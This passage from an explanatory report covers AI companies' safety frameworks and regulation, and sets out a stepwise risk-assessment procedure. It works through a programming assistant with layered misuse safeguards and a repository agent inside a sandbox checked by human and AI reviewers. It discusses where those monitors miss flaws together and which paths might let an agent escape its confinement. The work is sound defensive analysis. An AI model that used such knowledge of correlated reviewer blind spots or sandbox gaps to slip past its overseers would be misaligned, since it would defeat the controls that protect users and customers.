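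The percentages measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. The scoring also involved judgement, and the criteria come from a framework that some of the same researchers helped develop. A low total means that outsiders would struggle to predict what the company will do or to tell whether it has kept its promises, but it does not show that the company's products are unsafe.

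This matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. But a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can hardly violate that promise, so the law may give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

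In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and must model the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. Two companies could therefore use very different methods and both claim to comply. Regulators could make these claims easier to compare by requiring each company to publish its scenarios, its assumptions about dependence and the range around each estimate.

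Companies can write precise rules. Examples from 2026 are OpenAI's time limits for responding to alarms and Anthropic's checks before each hacking test. An outsider with access to the records could tell whether staff followed these rules. But the rules govern how a company runs its systems and responds to alarms, not how much risk a new product may create.

Companies can also weaken their rules. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or less demanding without a clear justification. Some changes may be sensible responses to new evidence, but outsiders can't tell which unless the company publishes the changes and the reasons for them.

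### A decision procedure

An assessor could combine these practices as follows. The last column shows where evidence alone cannot settle the matter.

| Step | What the assessor does | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort the scenarios | Group them by how severe the harm is and whether anyone could reverse it | How to compare different harms, such as deaths and financial losses |
| 2. Obtain a threshold | Find out how much risk the system may add | How much risk is tolerable, and what share each developer may have |
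| 3. Match evidence to claims | Decide what would show that each claim is true | How confident to be before accepting it |
| 4. Check the reach of testing | Calculate the number of trials, and require a fixed limit if it is impractical | How much testing it is reasonable to demand |
| 5. Count what local scores omit | Include safeguards that fail together and the risk from other developers | How cautious to be when data are missing |
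| 6. Deal with any gap | Restrict the system or delay it | How to weigh the lost benefits against the remaining risk |

The developer should sort the harms first, because the type of harm determines which safeguards can count. For a mild, reversible harm, a measured failure rate and a quick response may be enough. For a severe harm that develops slowly, the developer can rely on monitoring if rehearsals show that staff act in time. For a severe, irreversible harm, only safeguards that prevent the first event should count.

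When testing falls short, a fixed limit is not always possible, since a chatbot has to be able to answer its users. When it isn't, the developer has to restrict the system or wait. The developer could also ask for a higher threshold, but that would ask the public to accept more risk, so whoever set the threshold should decide.

Delay can also do harm, for example by postponing a medical discovery. Caputo and colleagues want assessors to consider benefits as well as risks, but warn that benefits are still hard to measure. Until measurement improves, a developer should at least have to say which benefits would be lost and whether a restricted release would provide most of them.

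### Applying it to the programming assistant

Suppose a regulator tolerates one serious cyberattack every 20 years from all programming assistants together, and gives each of ten developers an equal share. Each assistant may then add 0.005 attacks a year. Both the total and the equal shares are value judgements.

Attackers can misuse the company's service or steal the model. In the earlier example, theft accounts for 0.001 successful attacks a year. The more realistic of the earlier estimates for misuse, in which the classifier misses half of what gets past the refusal, is 0.005. The total is 0.006, which exceeds the assistant's share of 0.005.

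Suppose the company then offers the assistant only to customers whose identity it has checked, and this reduces the attempts from 100 a year to 20. The estimate for misuse falls to 0.001, and the total to 0.002. The company still has to support its estimate with tests. If *q* is the share of attempts that get past all three safeguards, and 1% of those attackers succeed, the limit is:

20 × q × 0.01 = 0.004

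q = 0.02, or 2%

Testers could show this with 95% confidence by running 315 trials with no more than two failures. At two weeks per trial, a dozen testers would need about a year. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, as estimated, the company has a 79% chance of passing. The testers would have to be at least as skilled as the attackers who remain after the identity checks, and those attackers may be more skilled than average.

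A fixed limit can deal with some of the other scenarios. If the assistant runs programs only in a closed environment without internet access, it can't carry out an attack itself, provided the environment works as intended. But a customer can still copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere.

If the model also knows enough biology to help someone make a pathogen, no feasible test could show a low enough failure rate, and no fixed limit is available. Without good evidence that the model can't provide the crucial help, the company should restrict it to a small group of vetted users or delay the release.

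The regulator also has to consider the company's competitors. A single competitor without safeguards would add about one attack a year, which is 20 times the tolerable total, so the other nine companies could not compensate for it.

### Applying it to the repository agent

The assessor has a different mix of evidence for the agent that edits one company's code. If the agent leaked payroll data, nobody could undo the harm. The company has a proof that the agent can't reach files outside the repository, so the assessor should test the proof's assumptions by trying misleading file paths, checking for an internet connection and looking for other accounts the agent could use. The company should also keep the payroll data on a separate computer, following the nuclear safety rule against relying on one barrier.

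Damage to the code itself is reversible if there is a backup that the agent can't alter. The assessor can confirm this by asking staff to restore the code from that backup.

The remaining danger is that the agent writes a serious flaw into software that customers use. The proof does not rule this out, because the agent is permitted to change that software. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 changes a year, 1 in 1,000 changes contains a serious flaw, and human reviewers miss 20% of these flaws. Customers would receive an average of 0.4 serious flaws a year, which is too high if the threshold is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

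The company might add an AI reviewer that also misses 20% of flaws. If its errors were independent of the human reviewers' errors, the figure would fall to 0.08, and the agent would pass. But flaws that are hard for people to notice may also be hard for a model to notice. If the AI reviewer misses half of the flaws that the human reviewers miss, the figure is 0.2, which is still too high.

The company could then limit the agent to 500 changes a year in software that customers use, and let it work more freely on internal tools. That would lower the figure to 0.05. The company can check the reviewers' error rates by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers find.

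Setting the threshold at one serious flaw every ten years is a value judgement, which the company would probably make alone, although its customers would suffer most of the harm. An assessor should ask whether those customers know about the threshold and have accepted it. The approval should also lapse if the company gives the agent a new action or connection, because the proof covers only those it already had.
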